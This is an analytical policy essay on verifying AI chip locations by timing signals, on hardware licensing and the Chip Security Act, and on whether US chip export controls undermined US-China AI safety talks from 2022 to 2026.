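Grunewald and Fist's preferred method of *location verification* measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and returns the signed number, and the server times the exchange.

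Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. In general:

**greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther. A cautious official might allow for radio signals, which travel at 300 km per millisecond. The chip's maximum possible distance would then rise to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

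Location is harder to verify in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. By the fibre formula, a chip would have to answer a server in Hanoi within 1.5 milliseconds to prove that it was on the Vietnamese side. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so an honest owner might fail the test unless the server were very close.

A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its key, because no signal can travel faster than light. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow answer proves very little. A chip that never answers may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off.

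Location verification identifies chips whose owners can't account for them, but it doesn't find the smuggled chips themselves. With a register, BIS could then see who bought and sold those chips. Grunewald and Fist think chip designers could add the feature to existing chips through a software update. The owner would choose when to run the test, and the designer would get no other data from the chip.

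Under an AI agreement, the test would help confirm that declared chips were where their owners said. But a radius of 1,000 km, though small enough to rule out China, is far too large to identify a building. To place a chip within 1 km, the whole exchange would have to take a hundredth of a millisecond, so inspectors would probably need their own server on the site.

More importantly, a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Forty thousand H100s running at 30 per cent of full speed could train a model to the 10^26 threshold in 97 days, or they could spend those 97 days answering customers' questions, and the location test would give the same result.

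### Limits built into hardware

Some hardware-enabled mechanisms would control what a chip does as well as report where it is. One is an *operating licence*, a signed digital permission that expires after a set time. Without renewal, the chip stops working or slows down. An export official could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that failed its location test.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an international regulator could issue such licences. It cites CNAS's "Secure, Governable Chips" (January 2024), so the think tanks that worked on export enforcement were also developing tools that could serve a treaty. A regulator could use licences to enforce a pause or to shut down a site that refused inspection. But it could not determine from the licence alone whether the site had broken the rules, so somebody would still have to check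 the workload.

A designer could also limit training directly by restricting how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a small group. Each group could still run finished models for customers, but training a very large model across many groups would be slow. The October 2022 chip rule similarly restricted only chips with fast links. It also showed the weakness of this approach, since DeepSeek trained V3 on chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the rule.

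*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a feature that requires new chips would take more than a year to reach most of the world's stock. It also describes a device called a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which inspectors could install next to an existing chip. Installing these devices would be quicker, but inspectors would first have to find the chips through owners' reports, spying or whistleblowers.

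### What Congress and Nvidia have done

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report chips that might have been diverted, and the department would have to study further methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that prosecutors had charged a Supermicro co-founder the week before.

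Later drafts gave companies easier options. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, accepts regular site audits, or certificates from American companies that they still control their chips, instead of a timing test. The version before Congress in November 2026 still offered this choice. If most companies skip the timing test, the act may reduce smuggling without producing the tested technology that an agreement would need.

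The July draft is some of the better evidence that safety-funded research influenced a law's wording. A month earlier, Grunewald and Fist had recommended timing a "ping" to "trusted landmark servers", and the draft lists ping-based checks "through a trusted, landmark server". The sponsors can't have taken the basic idea from that paper, because the bill already required location verification when it was introduced in May. "Landmark" is also an ordinary term among engineers who locate computers this way. But the drafters had probably read the paper or earlier work by the same circle.

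In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-leads the bill, said that Nvidia's engineers had reacted differently in private technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this." His account comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine.

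By then Nvidia had built something close to what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays.

Fleet Intelligence was optional until 30 November 2026. That day, with Huang about to face questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement targets companies like Megaspeed but does less about the many small sellers who, in Grunewald and Fist's model, most likely account for the trade.

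Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Epoch, the world had AI compute equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each of those chips equalled two or three H100s, the software would cover only about 1 per cent of that total. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, and the new requirement is too recent for anyone to know whether it does.

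Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This is close to the operating licence that safety researchers have proposed. The bill's value for safety would depend largely on whether it covered data centres in America.

The coalition behind the current bill may not be willing to go as far as he does. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed the Chip Security Act on the grounds that America is "in a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". That view gives no reason to want limits on American data centres.

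### Would China accept the devices?

The most serious objection is that using these tools against China could make them useless for an agreement with China. At the end of July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking but published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the charge. Still, the accusation shows how easily Beijing can present a location check as an American weapon.

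The problem would remain even without propaganda. When the United States enforces an export control, it monitors the chip's owner, and only the United States has to trust the device. Under an agreement to limit training, each country would monitor the other, so both would have to trust the devices. China would have to believe that a device on an Nvidia chip in Texas reports accurately, and that a similar device in Shanghai does nothing except report. If an American company designed the device, wrote its software and holds its keys, China has little reason to believe either.

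There are military reasons for suspicion too, since a rival that feared losing the race could use a precise register of data centres as a list of targets. Even for ordinary companies, the size and location of a cluster can be a commercial secret.

Security flaws are a further danger, because a mistake in software that runs on every chip of one type affects them all. If the software can only report a location, an attacker might learn where the chips are, but if it can switch chips off, an attacker who stole the keys could shut down data centres across a country.

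Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it requires much less than this. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, agrees with Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The passage it quotes is weaker. It only rules out reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), and it would not prevent Nvidia from adding either one voluntarily.

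This defence also limits the bill's value for safety. To reassure buyers, the bill's supporters have ruled out requiring the features that would let a regulator stop a dangerous training run. The remaining features can show where a chip is, but they are the least helpful for an AI agreement.

Open designs would address some concerns about trust. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so Chinese engineers can read the code and look for hidden functions. They would still need to know that the chip is running that code and that its circuits contain no hidden functions either. Nvidia's software uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but this reassures only people who already trust Nvidia.

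Joint inspection could go further, with engineers from both countries choosing devices at random from each batch and taking them apart. If 1 per cent of the devices had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Destroying 300 chips at $25,000 each would cost $7.5 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data centre. A separate device like a FlexHEG would be cheaper and simpler to examine than a whole AI chip, and the two countries could design it together. Inspectors would still have to recognise an alteration, however, which is difficult in circuits a few nanometres wide.

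Privacy is easier to protect. The timing test can prove that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact location. An agreement might need more precise locations, but the two governments could negotiate who sees them.

The objection is also weaker when applied to events so far. Beijing has kept out American chips mainly to reduce its dependence on them, and it would probably have done so without any talk of tracking. The back-door accusation may have been a pretext for an existing policy.

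The remaining argument for building the tools now is that if governments wait for a crisis before they design a verification device, they will have to rely on an untested one, and the chips already in use won't have it. If world AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI found since 2022, and every new chip has the device, chips with the device would make up 70 per cent of all compute after one year and 91 per cent after two. Inspectors could therefore see much more if installation began two years before an agreement.

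Those percentages hold only if Chinese chipmakers take part. American law can require a device on Nvidia's chips but not on Huawei's. An agreement would need Beijing to require similar devices on Chinese chips, and that will be harder to negotiate if Chinese officials know such devices only as a way for Washington to police Chinese buyers.

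## 2022 to 2026: Whether the controls cost cooperation on AI safety

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so rules to keep those systems under control would do little unless both countries accepted them. Critics of the chip controls say cutting China off from chips ended the chance of agreeing on such rules. Some supporters say a chip shortage gives China more reason to negotiate.

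Paul Triolo made the critics' case in the Cairo Review, writing that American policy had blocked and would keep blocking progress towards an international safety regime, because no rules could work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Beijing might refuse limits proposed by a country that is openly holding back China's AI industry, or suspect that safety proposals are another attempt at containment.

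The supporters' claim has two versions. In one, Washington trades chips for safety commitments. In the other, Washington offers no chips, but China still wants to limit a race it expects to lose. Dario Amodei's "entente" strategy is closer to the second.

If the critics are right, we would expect China to refuse or break off safety talks after new controls and cite them as the reason. If the controls are useful for bargaining, we would expect someone to offer to trade them away. The table pairs each step on AI safety with an American action on chips from around the same time.

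| Step on AI safety | American action on chips | Public link between the two |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023: both countries sign the Bletchley declaration | Controls tightened 15 days earlier | China had just criticised unilateral supply-chain measures |
| May 2024: official talks in Geneva | Controls of 2022 and 2023 in force | China protested against them at the talks |
| November 2024: statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Memory chips restricted 16 days later | Xi criticised technology barriers at the same meeting |
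| July 2025: China proposes a world AI organisation | Trump's AI plan called for stronger enforcement three days earlier | China's premier named chip supply as an obstacle |
| May 2026: agreement to hold new talks | H200 licences granted the same month | None announced |
| September 2026: regular dialogue and incident channel | No change to the controls | Washington kept chips out of the talks |
| November 2026: leaders discuss human control of AI | New rule three days earlier | China condemned the rule without threatening the talks |

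### Biden's last two years

Beijing sometimes stops talks to punish Washington, even on subjects unrelated to the dispute. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled or suspended eight lines of cooperation, including military and climate talks. Washington issued its first broad chip export rule that October. China objected, but the rule did not stop Xi Jinping from agreeing to restart the climate talks when he met Joe Biden in Bali five weeks later.

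On 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened the controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for cooperation on AI risks and opposed unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese officials presumably drafted most of it before they saw the new rule, so it was a response to the controls in general.

Two weeks later, at Bletchley Park in England, China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in declaring that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The next day, a smaller group made up of the United States and friendly countries agreed, without China, on how governments should help test new models. The group would probably have left China out even without the chip controls.

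Later that month Xi complained to Biden about export controls but agreed to official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the former CSET researcher and architect of the controls, co-led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry said its delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The White House said its delegation raised China's misuse of the technology. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

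The Geneva meeting is the critics' best evidence from these years, because China raised the controls at a meeting about safety and nothing came of it. But China did not publicly blame the controls for the lack of a second round, although it was willing to give such reasons in other cases. When it suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July, it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and China retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. China did not withdraw from the nuclear statement, but it gave up little by keeping to it, because neither country had shown any sign of wanting to let AI launch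 nuclear weapons.

### Paris and Shanghai in 2025

Triolo, who attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, describes a closed-door meeting where China presented a new network of organisations working on AI safety, including ways to test models. In his account, China was looking for partners more than two years after the first controls. China also signed the summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

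This fits badly with the idea that the controls had made Beijing unwilling to cooperate. Triolo gave a somewhat different warning, that the Trump administration's focus on export controls and on working closely with American developers could derail the network of national AI safety institutes that Britain had helped to start. On that account, the controls would harm cooperation by taking up Washington's attention.

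The controls conflicted more directly with what China proposed in Shanghai that July. Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation and listed the shortage of chips among the obstacles to progress. China presented safety and access to technology as one package. Washington could not accept the package and keep its controls, though it could have discussed safety separately.

### The three meetings of 2026

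At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), but they signed nothing on guardrails (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Nvidia dates its licences to sell H200 chips in China to the same month, according to Roll Call. Trump had announced those sales five months earlier, so the timing of the licences doesn't show that they were traded for the talks.

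On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking machines, even though these were what Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China accepted the proposal anyway, and within a week both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

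They left most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

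China continued to support the dialogue when Washington imposed new restrictions. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry protested, and also asked Washington to "make good use of" the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The ministry may have hoped to bring up the restrictions in the dialogue, as China had in Geneva.

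A harder test came on 16 November, when BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither statement threatened the AI talks, and the leaders met on the day the rule took effect.

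Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on military AI, but described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later only that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The second version would allow an AI to choose the targets as long as a person approved the operation.

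The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Chinese confirmation matters because the two sides' accounts do not always match. In September, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

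### The scientists' meetings

Unofficial contacts also continued. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023, the same month as the second chip rule. In Beijing the following March, the scientists proposed red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They later met in Venice and Shanghai.

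The forum's donors include Good Ventures, which also paid for much of the export-control research. A donor can want China to have fewer chips and still want Chinese and Western scientists to agree about what would be dangerous. But if the controls damaged official relations, Good Ventures was paying to repair harm that its other grants had helped cause.

Chinese participants could have learned who funded CSET and become more guarded, but there is no sign that this kept them away from the meetings. The meetings suggest that the controls did not end serious contact between experts. The meetings are much weaker evidence about governments, because a scientist can endorse a red line without having to enforce it.

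### Taiwan, tariffs and other quarrels

The record from 2022 to 2024 suggests that disputes over Taiwan threatened talks more than chip controls did. China twice suspended cooperation, citing Taiwan as the reason. At a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan again and warned Trump to avoid major setbacks in relations. Xiong's account of the meeting does not mention chips.

Trade also matters because the AI talks are now part of the trade negotiations. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury and trade officials led the American side, whereas Chhabra's delegation in Geneva had come from the White House and the State Department. A tariff fight could therefore interrupt the safety talks even if chip rules stayed the same. The current trade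 truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Chips are still one of the main strains on US-China relations. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improved relationship. But critics need to show that the dispute over chips specifically prevents safety talks, not just that it strains the relationship as a whole.

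### Has Washington used the controls as leverage?

The United States has not tried to trade chip controls for safety commitments in any of the talks described here, and in September 2026 it ruled the subject out. Making such a trade later may be difficult if Congress writes the controls into law, as the defence bill would partly do, because a president would then have less to offer. According to Roll Call, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump in September of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set the policy in law.

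Beijing may not value the chips on offer much either, since it has let few H200s into the mainland. It would probably value better chips or chipmaking machines more, but those are what Congress most wants to withhold.

The second version of the leverage argument, that China seeks limits because it is behind, is harder to dismiss. China has asked for cooperation on AI risk throughout this period, and a country short of chips would have reason to. But China asked both when Washington was tightening the controls and when Washington was loosening them. It would also gain from talks in other ways, such as recognition as an equal power and a say in rules that others might write without it.

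### What can the timing show?

New controls did not reliably stop safety talks, and China reached agreements on AI within days or weeks of controls it condemned. This is good evidence that the controls did not make cooperation impossible, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm to it, because every agreement so far has involved little sacrifice. None limits what either country may build, requires an inspection or obliges a developer to stop.

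The critics' more plausible claim is that the controls reduce the chance of an agreement requiring sacrifices, but the record provides little evidence either way. Suppose the chance of a binding agreement by the end of 2026 would have been 10 per cent without the controls, and the controls either left it there or halved it to 5 per cent. The chance of no agreement is then 90 per cent if the controls did no harm and 95 per cent if they did. After seeing no agreement, someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of harm at about 51 per cent.

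The timing also doesn't show why official talks resumed in 2026. Washington had loosened the chip controls, which fits the critics' theory, but there was also a trade truce, and new models had become far better at hacking. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. Any of these three changes could have brought the two governments together. The November rule is a better test because little else changed in the three days between it and the summit, but a reaction could have come later.

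The controls could also make talks less candid without ending them. The former American officials in Chow's article valued the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. For the same reason, a Chinese official might not want to report a serious incident to a government that is trying to hold China back.

In November 2026, Trump's position was a more visible obstacle to joint rules. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the campaign for chip controls made this race argument more persuasive, the campaign may have hurt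 cooperation more by hardening Washington's position than by offending Beijing.
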